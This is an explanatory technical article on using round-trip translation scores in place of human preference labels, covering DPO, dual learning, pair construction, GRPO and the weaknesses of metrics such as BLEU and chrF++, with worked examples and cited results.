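# Round-trip consistency as an automatic substitute for human preference labels

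## What is a round-trip check, and why might it replace a human label?

A round-trip check converts something into another form, converts it back, and measures how much of the original is preserved. For example, translating an English sentence into German and back, then comparing the two English sentences, gives a rough measure of how good the German was. People who could not read the target language used this check long before neural machine translation. Researchers have since used it to create training data for language models, where it replaces a person who would otherwise read two outputs and mark the better one.

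### Preference pairs and the people who label them

A language model that has only had its basic training on large amounts of text will produce both good and bad answers. Developers then fine-tune it by continuing its training on a smaller, more targeted set of examples. One common kind of example is the preference pair, which consists of two outputs for the same input, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". The marks are relative. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer need not be correct, and that a model can learn something even from a pair in which both answers are wrong. Pairs are popular because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one.

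To get a label, a developer has the model answer a prompt twice and shows both answers to a labeller, who picks one. In many interfaces, the labeller also rates how strong the preference is, on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though training usually uses only which answer was preferred. In translation, labels can also come from corrections. For *Tower+* (2025), a family of multilingual models specialising in translation, professional linguists corrected an earlier system's output, and each corrected version became the chosen text and the original the rejected one. Linguists also chose directly between translations.

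Collecting human labels takes money and, more importantly, attention. Lambert puts a single human preference at about one dollar or more in 2026, sometimes above ten, against less than a cent for a judgement from a strong AI model. Labels for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) cost less, at an estimated 10 to 70 cents per pair, with trained annotators spending between ten seconds and five minutes on each. Hard material takes longer. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators needed about 419 seconds to pick the better of two long answers, and only 455 when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked, so most of the time presumably went into reading and deciding. Teams also tend to need new labels for each new model, because comparisons work best when they come from the current model or a close relative. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a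 labelling company at half a million dollars.

Translation is worse than most tasks in this respect because the labeller has to know two languages well. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, gave professional translators as much time as they wanted to find the errors in English–Russian translations. They took a median of 6.31 minutes per segment (roughly a paragraph), compared with 34 seconds in the standard evaluation at the Conference on Machine Translation, the field's annual contest. The professionals found about seven times as many errors, 4.66 per segment against 0.65. At their pace, labelling 10,000 preference pairs with two translations each would take about 2,100 hours, more than a working year for one person. Choosing between two translations should be faster than listing every error, though the 419-second figure suggests the saving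 may be small.

Even experts often disagree about which of two translations is better. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had three professional linguists mark errors in the same pairs of English–Russian translations, then used the marks to infer which translation each linguist rated better. The linguists agreed with one another 75.3 per cent of the time. Native Russian speakers with strong English but no training in translation agreed with the linguists in 68 per cent of cases. An automatic label is therefore an alternative to human labels that a second expert would disagree with about a quarter of the time.

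For many languages, annotators are hard to find. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected 233,319 comparisons, which they call the largest multilingual preference dataset so far. The annotators came from five countries, and the project used English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. They say existing preference datasets are almost exclusively in English. The researchers who built *AfriHate* (2025), a hate speech dataset in African languages, could not get annotators for those languages on the commonly used marketplaces Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, so they trained native speakers themselves. *A Gamified Evaluation and Recruitment Platform for Low Resource Language Machine Translation* (2025) includes an anecdote about a team that entered the 2024 conference contest with a system for Aragonese, Asturian and Aranese. The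 team had automatic scores, but none of its members spoke the languages, so they could not tell whether the output was grammatical or correct.

### What training does with a pair

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, devised a widely used way of training on such pairs, known as DPO. They start from an old statistical model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every output $y$ has a hidden quality $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of a labeller preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference in quality:

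$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal quality gives a chance of one half.

Earlier methods trained a separate network to estimate $r$ and then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards outputs with a high estimate. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut. If a model maximises $r$ while paying a penalty for straying from its starting point, then $r$ equals a quantity one can read off the model's own probabilities, plus a term that is the same for every output to a given input. In a comparison of two outputs that extra term cancels. What remains is a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

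$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \dfrac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

- $x$ is the input, $y_w$ the chosen output and $y_l$ the rejected one (the letters stand for "win" and "lose").
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to output $y$.
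- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before the training. The ratio $\rho(y)$ therefore measures how much more or less likely an output has become since the start.
- $\beta$ sets how strongly the method holds the model to the reference. A larger value holds it closer.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the dataset. The minus sign turns "make the labelled choice probable" into "make the loss small".

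At the start of training, both ratios equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss on every pair is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. Suppose the model then doubles the probability of the chosen output and halves that of the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value in the brackets after $\sigma$ rises to about 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63. Training repeats such small steps over many thousands of pairs. DPO has alternatives, and it does not always suit translation. In the work on *Tower+*, it brought little or no gain in translation quality, and the developers switched to a weighted variant.

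The formula works the same way whoever supplies the label, so in mechanical terms, replacing human labels only means that a program fills the slots $y_w$ and $y_l$ instead of a linguist. But the formula also treats every label as correct. Each step is larger the more firmly the model's current ranking contradicts the label, so a wrong label on a pair that the model already ranks correctly pushes the model especially hard in the wrong direction. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences are noisy with little bias, while synthetic ones have little noise and more bias. Noise tends to average out over a large dataset, but the model learns a bias that runs through all of the data.

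### The round trip, step by step

A round trip needs an input $x$, a forward model $F$, a backward model $G$ and a measure of similarity:

1. The forward model produces a candidate, $y = F(x)$.
2. The backward model maps the candidate to a reconstruction, $x' = G(y)$.
3. An automatic metric compares the reconstruction with the input and returns a score, $s = \mathrm{sim}(x, x')$.

$F$ and $G$ may be the same network used in two directions. Because a language model samples its output, the same $x$ yields different candidates on different tries, and the candidate with the higher $s$ can be labeled "chosen". *DuPO* (She, Bao and colleagues, 2025) uses a distance $d$ instead of a similarity. It defines two tasks as a dual pair if $d(x, G(F(x)))$ stays below some tolerance for every input, and it makes the reward for a candidate $y$ proportional to $\exp(-\lambda\, d(x, G(y)))$. The reward is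 highest for a perfect reconstruction and decays as the distance grows, faster for larger $\lambda$.

The paper's example shows why translating back into English is useful. The source sentence is "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", and there are two German candidates, one correct and one in which the fox sleeps beside the dog. Suppose the backward model always renders "schnelle" as "fast".

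| German candidate | Words shared with the English original | Reconstruction | Original words that return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Der schnelle braune Fuchs springt über den faulen Hund | 0 of 9 | The fast brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | 8 of 9 |
| Der schnelle braune Fuchs schläft neben dem faulen Hund | 0 of 9 | The fast brown fox sleeps beside the lazy dog | 6 of 9 |

A program that counts matching words can't distinguish the two candidates by comparing them directly with the English, since neither shares any words with it. Telling them apart takes a bilingual reader or a trained model that scores translations against their source. Once each candidate is translated back into English, counting matching words is enough. This matters most for languages without a dependable scoring model. In *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, Attia and Fikri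 (2026) worked with Wolof, Dyula and Central Aymara, among other languages, and generally avoided learned metrics for their translations for this reason. They could still score the English that came back by counting matching character and word sequences.

She and colleagues use the "fast" for "quick" slip to show how a correct translation can lose points because of the backward model. Such slips often matter less in a preference pair than in an absolute score. Both candidates above contain "schnelle", so both lose the same word and their ranking stays the same. The label goes wrong when the backward model fails to recover a word that only the better candidate contains.

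### Three uses of back-translation

Researchers translate text back into the language it came from, or might have come from, for several purposes, and they use "back-translation" so loosely that the term can be confusing.

Back-translation most often means a way of making training data. To improve an English–German system, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, took German text that had no English counterpart and translated it into English by machine. They then trained the system with the synthetic English as input and the genuine German as the target. This raised BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a human translation, by 2.8 to 3.4 points. Pairing the same sort of German text with a dummy source instead added only about half a point for a single system. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018) later applied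 the method to hundreds of millions of sentences. The method doesn't involve scoring translations, and it isn't a full round trip because the German is translated into English but not back again.

Back-translation also works with a poor backward model. When Sennrich and colleagues improved their German–English system from 22.3 to 28.3 BLEU, the English–German system trained on its output improved only from 26.0 to 26.6. The machine errors are in the input, so the model still learns to produce sentences that a person wrote. Bathla, Singla and Singla (2026) show in *Back-Translation Still Matters* that this property is still important with modern language models. They trained a small model with little knowledge of Odia, an Indian language, using its own translations as targets. After three rounds, 99 per cent of its supposed Odia contained no Odia script. With 1,000 human-translated pairs alone,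 the same model scored 42.05 on a learned quality metric, and adding back-translation raised the score to 72.62.

The second use is checking translation quality. A person who cannot read the target language translates a text into it and back, then reads the result. Attia and Fikri trace this use to work by Huang in 1990. Nobody trains a model on the outcome, so a misleading result leads to only one bad judgement by the user.

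Round-trip preference learning belongs to a third use, in which the result of the check becomes a training signal. It starts from source-language text, so English sentences alone are enough to train a system that translates into Wolof. But it lacks the human-written target-language text that protected Sennrich and colleagues' method. The model generates both translations in a preference pair, and the backward model's mistakes directly affect the score used to choose between them.

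### Dual learning

The training signal goes back to *Dual Learning for Machine Translation* (Xia, He and colleagues, 2016), which describes a game between two agents. One knows only language A, and the other knows only language B. The first agent sends a sentence $s$ through an A-to-B translation model. The second agent receives the translation, $s_{\text{mid}}$, and can judge whether it is a natural sentence in B, but not whether it is a correct translation, because she never sees the original. She sends it back through a B-to-A model, and the first agent checks whether the result is consistent with $s$.

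The reward for a translation combines the two agents' reports:

$$r = \alpha \, r_1 + (1 - \alpha)\, r_2, \qquad r_1 = \mathrm{LM}_B(s_{\text{mid}}), \qquad r_2 = \log P(s \mid s_{\text{mid}}; \Theta_{BA})$$

The term $r_1$ measures fluency as the log-likelihood of the translation under a language model trained only on text in B. The term $r_2$ is the log-probability that the backward model, with parameters $\Theta_{BA}$, assigns to the original sentence when given the translation. Later methods instead compare two finished sentences, the original and its back-translation. Training raises the probability of translations in proportion to their reward and also adjusts the backward model to recover the original more reliably. Xia and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.005 by cross-validation, which gave fluency 0.5% of the weight.

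"Dual Learning for Machine Translation" tested the method on English and French, using 12 million human-translated sentence pairs in one setting and a tenth of them in another. The extra training material was untranslated news text. With the smaller set, French-to-English quality rose from 22.27 to 27.50 BLEU, level with the 27.49 that ordinary training reached on all 12 million pairs. English-to-French rose from 25.32 to 28.73.

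In the same setting, they also measured how closely English sentences matched their reconstructions via French. The score rose from 28.28 to 48.94 BLEU, a gain of 20.7 points, while the translations gained 3.4 and 5.2. Some gap is natural, since the method trains both models to reconstruct the original sentence, but a gap this large makes a rising round-trip score weak evidence of how much the translations have improved.

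### Two assumptions

The score is informative about the candidate only if the output preserves the information in the input. Translation mostly meets this condition. However, German has a formal and an informal "you" and English has one word for both, so a good English translation may be translated back into German with the wrong one. Other tasks don't meet the condition at all. In an example from She and colleagues, the answer to a sum is 8, and nobody could recover the question from that.

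The other assumption is that the backward model is competent and does not mask the forward model's errors. Attia and Fikri needed no translated text for their own training, but they started from NLLB, a translation system for some 200 languages that, as Bathla and colleagues observe, had already been trained on large collections of human translations. Languages with the fewest annotators also tend to have the least translated text, so round-trip labels are most attractive where the backward model is likely to be weakest.

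A strong backward model causes a different problem. The skill that lets it recover the meaning of a good translation also lets it guess the meaning of a bad one, so the two halves of the assumption conflict. Given "Der schnell braun Fuchs springen über faul Hund", in which nearly every ending is wrong, a good German–English system will probably return the fox sentence in clean English, and the score will then be close to perfect. A candidate that leaves the English untranslated may also come back intact. The fluency term in dual learning penalises both candidates, but only lightly.

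## How does a round trip become a preference pair?

Researchers turn round trips into preference pairs in two ways. In candidate ranking, they sample several translations of a sentence and use the round trip to rank them. In source recovery, they translate a sentence with a strong translator, have the model in training translate it back, and mark the original as preferred over the model's version. The two methods train opposite directions of translation, and the metric plays a much smaller part in source recovery.

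### Candidate ranking

This procedure runs the same round trip on several candidates and compares their scores:

1. Take a source sentence $x$.
2. Sample $K$ candidates $y_1, \dots, y_K$ from the forward model.
3. Translate each candidate back and compare the result with $x$, which gives a round-trip score $s_k$.
4. Where two scores differ by more than a margin threshold $\delta$, store $x$ with the higher-scoring candidate as chosen and the lower-scoring one as rejected.
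5. Train the forward model on the stored pairs with DPO.

Both outputs in the pair are translations of $x$, so DPO trains the forward direction. The reconstructions affect the label but do not appear in the pair.

*PROST-LLM* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built pairs this way for speech translation between English and French. The model produced two candidate translations of each recording, and the same model translated both back. A speech recogniser transcribed the original and the back-translations so that they could be compared with BLEU, and a pair stayed in the dataset if its two scores differed by more than 0.1. Recordings in a single language were enough, and worked somewhat better than recordings from a paired corpus.

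Suppose the forward model produces three German candidates for the sentence "She missed the last train because the meeting ran late". The scores below are invented and illustrate a metric that compares meaning.

| | German candidate | Reconstruction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sie hat den letzten Zug verpasst, weil die Besprechung länger dauerte. | She missed the last train because the meeting ran longer. | 0.91 |
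| B | Sie verpasste den letzten Zug, weil sich das Treffen in die Länge zog. | She missed the last train because the meeting dragged on. | 0.88 |
| C | Sie nahm den letzten Zug, weil das Treffen spät anfing. | She took the last train because the meeting started late. | 0.55 |

A and B are both good translations, while C wrongly says that she catches the train. The three candidates form three pairs: A over B with a gap of 0.03, A over C with a gap of 0.36, and B over C with a gap of 0.33. A best-against-worst rule keeps only A over C, while a threshold of 0.1 also keeps B over C.

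It makes sense to drop the pair that ranks A over B, because their scores differ only in that the backward model chose "ran longer" for one and "dragged on" for the other, and a German reader might well prefer B. The choice of metric matters even in this simple case, since a program that counted shared words would have given B and C the same score, 8 out of 10.

### Source recovery

The other procedure needs a strong translator, which can be a person or a machine. The model in training is the student:

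1. Take a text $s$.
2. Obtain a translation $t$ of it from the strong translator.
3. Have the student translate $t$ back, which gives $\hat{s}$.
4. Score $\hat{s}$ against $s$, and drop the example if the two are too similar.
5. Store the instruction to translate $t$ as the input, $s$ as chosen and $\hat{s}$ as rejected.
6. Train the student on the stored pairs with DPO.

*Backtranslation Augmented Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation* (Ghassabi, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) uses this construction, with BLEU and a learned metric as filters.

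Suppose the strong translator returns candidate A for the train sentence, and the student turns it into "She has missed the last train because the discussion lasted longer". The two procedures then store quite different records:

| | Candidate ranking | Source recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The English original, to translate into German | German sentence A, to translate into English |
| Chosen | German sentence A | The English original |
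| Rejected | German sentence C | The student's stiff English version |
| Direction trained | English to German | German to English |
| Role of the metric | Picks the chosen output and drops close pairs | Drops pairs only |

Training English-to-German translation by source recovery would therefore start from German text. Ghassabi and colleagues report results for English to German but describe their starting texts as English. If the starting texts were English, any gain must have come indirectly, through a network that handles both directions.

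In source recovery the metric cannot reverse a label, because the original is always the chosen text, but the label can still be wrong. If the student writes "because the meeting overran", it has translated the German correctly, but its sentence is still the rejected text. A filter based on matching words may even favour such a pair, since it keeps examples whose wording differs from the original. If the strong translator $t$ leaves out the word for "last", the chosen text contains a detail that was missing from the student's input, and DPO rewards the student for making things up.

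In return, the chosen side is text that a person wrote, which candidate ranking doesn't provide. But languages with few annotators often lack a strong translator too, so candidate ranking may be their only option.

### How many candidates, and which to pair

A pair needs only two candidates, but most preference pipelines sample more. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a set of Japanese models, describes sampling four answers per prompt and pairing the highest-scoring with the lowest. *BEACON* (2025) compares always drawing sixteen samples with starting at three and adding more as needed, up to sixteen. Most evidence on the best number comes from work like this, in which a trained model scored the outputs directly, so it applies to round trips only by analogy.

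Sampling more candidates mainly improves the chosen output. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the chosen output's quality matters more than the rejected one's, and cites experiments in which pairing the best candidate with a random one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst.

Rejecting the worst answer can backfire. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, raised the number of chatbot answers per prompt from 5 to 200 and found that pairing the best answer with the worst stopped helping and made some models worse. They then marked seven points in each prompt's range of scores, from the minimum to the maximum, and trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings. The most useful rejected answer usually scored about two standard deviations below the mean, some way above the minimum. For one Llama model, this choice raised the win rate on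 a standard chat benchmark by about 3 percentage points over the usual method. A simple approximation is to choose the best of all the samples and reject the worst of only five.

Another reason to distrust the extremes is that the lowest of 200 round-trip scores may well belong to a decent translation that the backward model garbled.

*Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways of picking pairs from 8, 16 or 32 candidate translations, ranked by their average similarity to one another. Before training, the Chinese-to-English system scored 60.3 on BLEURT, a learned quality metric. Training on pairs of the best and worst candidates raised this to between 63.3 and 63.9, and including the middle candidate made little difference. Pairing each candidate with the next one down the list did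 worst. With 32 candidates, this method produced 31 pairs per sentence and a score of 60.4, almost no better than before training.

Using more pairs per sentence can help if the candidates in each pair differ enough in score. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *M²PO*, ranked eight candidates and paired the best with the worst, the second-best with the second-worst, and so on. They weighted the four pairs in proportion to their score gaps. This raised XCOMET, another learned metric, from 89.16 with a single pair per sentence to 89.67. Eight candidates allow 28 possible pairs, but many would match closely ranked candidates. Yang and colleagues' result suggests that using all of them without a threshold is a bad idea.

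The candidates must also differ enough to be worth ranking. Attia and Fikri sampled at a temperature of 1.8, which makes a model pick unlikely words more often than the 0.7 used by Yang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues took half their candidates from a stronger outside model. In *Cycle Consistency as Reward*, Bahng, Chan and colleagues (2025) rank image captions by how well an image generator can rebuild the picture from them. They drew captions from eleven models, including older ones whose short, inaccurate captions would serve as bad examples.

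### The backward model

A backward model that samples its output returns something different each time, so a score from a single reconstruction is noisy, and averaging over several reduces the noise. Suppose the random error in each score follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. Two candidates whose true scores differ by 0.03, like A and B, then come out in the wrong order about 34 per cent of the time with one reconstruction each, and about 17 per cent with five. When the gap is 0.33, one reconstruction each almost always gives the right order. Discarding close pairs may therefore take less compute than measuring them precisely.

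Bahng and colleagues tested averaging on captions, and the benefit tapered off at around five reconstructions. Attia and Fikri made four back-translations of each candidate. When She and colleagues applied the method to rerank a finished model's solutions to maths problems, they used eight backward attempts per answer. But averaging only removes errors that vary. If the backward model renders "schnelle" as "fast" every time, a hundred reconstructions will all contain the same error.

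The same network can serve as both the forward and the backward model, as it did for Xu and colleagues, Attia and Fikri, and She and colleagues. This saves memory, and what the network learns in one direction may carry over to the other. Attia and Fikri describe their training as acting on the back-translations. If so, their translations into Wolof presumably improved because the same weights produce both.

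A single network used for both directions can make the same mistake each way. If it wrongly links a German word with an English one, the return trip reverses the mistake and the score stays high. A separate model for the return trip is less likely to share the error. Bahng and colleagues used one fixed image generator, Stable Diffusion 3, to rebuild pictures from all the captions, which also kept the scores comparable.

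A shared network's weights stay fixed while it scores translations if the pairs are built before training. If scoring happens during training, the weights change with every update, unless the developer freezes a copy of the network to do the scoring.

### What a pair costs

With $K$ candidates and $M$ reconstructions of each, candidate ranking takes $K + KM$ generations per source sentence. Xu and colleagues' set-up uses four generations to produce at most one pair. The train example takes six, whether we keep one pair or all three, because every pair reuses the same scores. Eight candidates with five reconstructions each would take 48. Source recovery takes two, or one if the corpus already contains the translations.

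These are costs before filtering. If a threshold removes half the pairs, the price of each surviving pair doubles.

Even so, generating the translations costs little. Wang and colleagues paid $4.29 for about 110,000 candidate translations from GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, or roughly 0.004 cents each. At that price, 48 generations cost about a fifth of a cent, compared with at least ten cents for a human label in Skywork-Reward-V2. Their sentences were around 20 words long, and longer texts would cost more.

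### Using the scores without making pairs

A developer can also skip the pairs and use the scores directly as rewards. Attia and Fikri and She and colleagues both do this with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares each candidate with the rest of its group. It converts each score into an advantage:

$$A_k = \frac{s_k - \mathrm{mean}(s_1, \dots, s_K)}{\mathrm{std}(s_1, \dots, s_K)}$$

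For the three German candidates, the mean is 0.78 and the standard deviation 0.163. Candidate A gets an advantage of $(0.91 - 0.78)/0.163 = 0.80$, B gets 0.61, and C gets −1.41. Training then makes candidates with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, by maximising

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|y_k|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_k|}\min\Big(w_{k,t}\,A_k,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_{k,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_k\Big)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

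- $|y_k|$ is the length of candidate $k$ in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model generates one at a time.
- $w_{k,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the current model, divided by its probability under the version of the model that sampled the candidate.
- The clip function limits this ratio to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Attia and Fikri set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2, so a good candidate earns nothing further once its tokens are 20 per cent more likely than before.
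- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model has moved from the frozen reference, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for it, as in DPO. Attia and Fikri used 0.04.

It is possible to compare this with pairs on the same three scores. At the very start of DPO training, every pair pushes its chosen output up and its rejected output down with equal force, whatever the score gap. Counting each such push as one unit, and ignoring GRPO's correction for length, gives:

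| Method | A (0.91) | B (0.88) | C (0.55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| All three pairs | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Pairs with a gap above 0.1 | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| GRPO advantage | +0.80 | +0.61 | −1.41 |

Pairs and GRPO use different units, so only the proportions within a row matter. Pairing only the best translation with the worst leaves out B, which is also a good translation. Using all three pairs doesn't raise B either, because its win over C and its loss to A cancel out. With the threshold, the result is close to GRPO's, and A and B rise together while C falls about twice as far. A sensible threshold recovers much of what a developer loses by reducing scores to labels.

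GRPO doesn't always preserve the size of a gap, either, because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores. With only two candidates, the advantages are always +1 and −1, however close the scores. With three scores of 0.91, 0.90 and 0.89, the advantages are 1.22, 0 and −1.22, about as large as in the train example, although the score differences are probably noise. A threshold of 0.1 would discard all three pairs.

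How much this matters depends on whether the size of a gap is meaningful. She et al. give the example of a sentence about the West losing touch with its Greek roots, with two Chinese translations. Measured against a human reference, the translations scored 45.85 and 28.65 BLEU. Their reconstructions scored 82.07 and 16.11, so the order stayed the same but the gap grew from 17 points to 66. She et al. interpret the lower score as a sign of poor translation. But the reconstruction that received it is a fair paraphrase of the English, in the present tense instead of the past. Chinese verbs do not mark tense, so the backward model had to guess. A preference pair would keep the order and discard the exaggerated gap.

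Bahng and colleagues found more direct evidence for using pairs when they trained a separate model to judge captions. The model agreed with a benchmark's ranking of captions 58.0 per cent of the time when trained on pairs, but only 41.9 per cent when trained to predict the raw round-trip score. The researchers suggest that pairs capture relative preferences better. One likely reason is that a cluttered picture is hard to rebuild from any caption, so raw scores partly measure the difficulty of the picture. Comparing captions of the same picture removes that effect. GRPO also removes it by subtracting the group's mean, so this result is stronger evidence against raw scores than against GRPO.

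Training on stored pairs and training with GRPO also differ in practice. Developers can build a set of pairs once, inspect it, have a bilingual reader check a sample, and train on it several times. But the pairs show what the model produced before training, so they go out of date as it improves. GRPO keeps sampling from the current model, so translation, back-translation and scoring all have to run during training. She et al. used 16 candidates for each of 512 prompts in a batch, which makes 8,192 translations. Each needs at least one back-translation before the model can learn from the batch.

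Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on translation, using the same non-round-trip reward for both. Their weighted pairs reached 89.67 on XCOMET, while GRPO reached 89.15 and took eight times as long to train. The comparison somewhat favours the pairs, because half of their candidates came from GPT-4o-mini, whereas GRPO learns from the model's own samples, and because Wang and colleagues generated and scored the candidates before training began.

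## Which automatic metric should act as the judge?

The metric that compares a sentence with its reconstruction decides which translation becomes the chosen output, or how much reward a candidate earns. Researchers developed most such metrics for another job, comparing a machine translation with a reference, which is a person's translation of the same text. In a round trip, the original sentence takes the place of the reference. (Round trips through pictures need image similarity metrics instead.)

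### Counting shared words and letters

BLEU counts word sequences. It takes every run of one, two, three and four words in the reconstruction and works out what share of each length also occurs in the original, which gives $p_1$ to $p_4$. It then combines them:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

BP, the brevity penalty, lowers the score of a reconstruction shorter than the original. Because the formula multiplies the shares, a sentence with no matching four-word sequence scores zero unless the program applies a correction. This seldom matters over a whole test set but matters a great deal for single sentences.

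The metric chrF counts runs of one to six letters instead, and chrF++ adds single words and pairs of words. For each length it computes precision (the share of the reconstruction's pieces that occur in the original) and recall (the share of the original's pieces that occur in the reconstruction). It averages these over all eight lengths to get $\text{chrP}$ and $\text{chrR}$:

$$\text{chrF++} = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{\text{chrP}\cdot\text{chrR}}{\beta^2\,\text{chrP}+\text{chrR}}$$

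chrF++ usually sets $\beta$ to 2, which gives recall more weight. Because it counts matching letters, a word with the wrong ending gets partial credit. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) gives the example of Hausa *littafi* ("book"), whose plural is *littattafai*. BLEU treats the two as unrelated words, while chrF++ gives credit for the letters they share.

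Both metrics can get a simple case wrong. Suppose the original is "The quick fox is not here". One German candidate is correct and uses "schnelle", which the backward model returns as "fast". The other uses "flinke", which comes back as "quick", but it leaves out "nicht". Ignoring spaces, the counts are:

| Pieces compared | "The fast fox is not here": precision | Recall | "The quick fox is here": precision | Recall |
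|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 letter | 15/19 | 15/20 | 17/17 | 17/20 |
| 2 letters | 13/18 | 13/19 | 15/16 | 15/19 |
| 3 letters | 11/17 | 11/18 | 13/15 | 13/18 |
| 4 letters | 9/16 | 9/17 | 11/14 | 11/17 |
| 5 letters | 8/15 | 8/16 | 9/13 | 9/16 |
| 6 letters | 7/14 | 7/15 | 8/12 | 8/15 |
| 1 word | 5/6 | 5/6 | 5/5 | 5/6 |
| 2 words | 3/5 | 3/5 | 3/4 | 3/5 |
| Average | 0.648 | 0.622 | 0.837 | 0.692 |

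The sentence with the harmless synonym scores 62.7, while the one with the opposite meaning scores 71.7. BLEU also ranks them the wrong way round, but by a smaller margin, 53.7 against 57.9. Swapping "quick" for "fast" breaks every character sequence that overlaps those five letters, whereas dropping "not" removes three letters and leaves nearly everything else intact. A preference pair built on either score would train the model to leave out the negation.

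Word overlap is still informative over many sentences, because a translation with more mistakes usually returns fewer of the original words. But it can understate mistakes in short words that carry a lot of meaning, such as "not", numbers and pronouns.

### Comparing meanings

A neural language model can represent each word as a vector (a list of numbers), with similar vectors for words that people use in similar ways. BERTScore matches each word with its closest counterpart in the other sentence. Its recall is the average similarity of those matches:

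$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\,\cos(x_i,\, x'_j)$$

Here $x_i$ and $x'_j$ are the word vectors of the original and the reconstruction, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Precision is the same comparison in the other direction, and the final score combines the two. SBERT (Sentence-BERT) represents each sentence as one vector and takes the cosine between the two vectors. Both methods give nearly full credit when "fast" replaces "quick", but neither reliably detects the missing "not". In BERTScore, five of the six words in the original still have a very close match, and a sentence and its negation often have similar SBERT vectors because they are about the same thing.

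BLEURT and COMET use human ratings. *FUSE* (2025), a study of metrics for Indigenous languages, explains that BLEURT is the language model BERT, trained further to evaluate translations, while COMET builds on XLM-R, a model pre-trained on 100 languages, and learns to predict human scores. Raters mark a lost negation as a serious error, so these metrics can learn to penalise it. COMET takes the source, the translation and the reference as inputs. On the return leg of a round trip, the source is the candidate itself, so COMET has to process Wolof or Dyula even though the two sentences being compared are in English.

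Of the automatic metrics, trained ones agree best with people, but they are much better at comparing whole systems than translations of a single sentence. *ReMedy* (Tan and Monz, 2025) compiles results on human ratings from the 2022 machine translation conference. The 13-billion-parameter version of MetricX, a Google metric, ranked pairs of translation systems in the same order as the raters 85.0 per cent of the time. For pairs of translations of the same sentence, the comparison that a preference label records, the figure was 58.8 per cent. This sentence-level measure also counts ties, so random guessing would get less than half right.

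Some of the shortfall comes from the human ratings. Tan and Monz cite Kendall's tau correlations between annotators of 0.2 to 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement. If there are no ties, two annotators put between 60 and about 72 per cent of pairs in the same order. COMET learns to predict each rating as a number, whereas Tan and Monz trained on pairs, using the Bradley–Terry model behind DPO. With the same base network, this raised accuracy from 82.8 to 85.8 per cent on systems and from 54.5 to 55.4 per cent on sentences.

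A developer who judges round trips with BLEURT or COMET still relies on human labels, because these metrics were trained on people's ratings of thousands of translations. Those translations came from other systems, though, and were often in other languages.

### Round trips judged by chrF++

Attia and Fikri ran the most direct test of different judges. They trained two sizes of NLLB, with 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters, on round trips from English through six languages. The English came from the 6,000 training sentences of NLLB-MD, a set of human translations, without the translations. They trained with GRPO for two passes over the data, using the chrF++ similarity between the original English and the reconstruction as the reward. They also used chrF++ to evaluate new translations into each language against human references.

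They compared the method with ordinary back-translation and two other baselines. An unsupervised method from 2018 trains a model to repair corrupted sentences and to reconstruct sentences after a round trip, while a second network pushes the two languages' internal representations together. The last baseline also makes round trips, but trains the model to predict the original sentence word by word, without reinforcement learning. These are the results for the smaller model, with the larger model's averages at the bottom:

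| Language | Before training | Back-translation | Unsupervised method | Round trip, ordinary training | Round trip, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Aymara | 24.38 | 27.34 | 24.85 | 26.68 | 28.13 |
| Wolof | 20.73 | 23.57 | 19.89 | 22.84 | 23.96 |
| Dyula | 18.03 | 20.13 | 20.82 | 21.89 | 22.50 |
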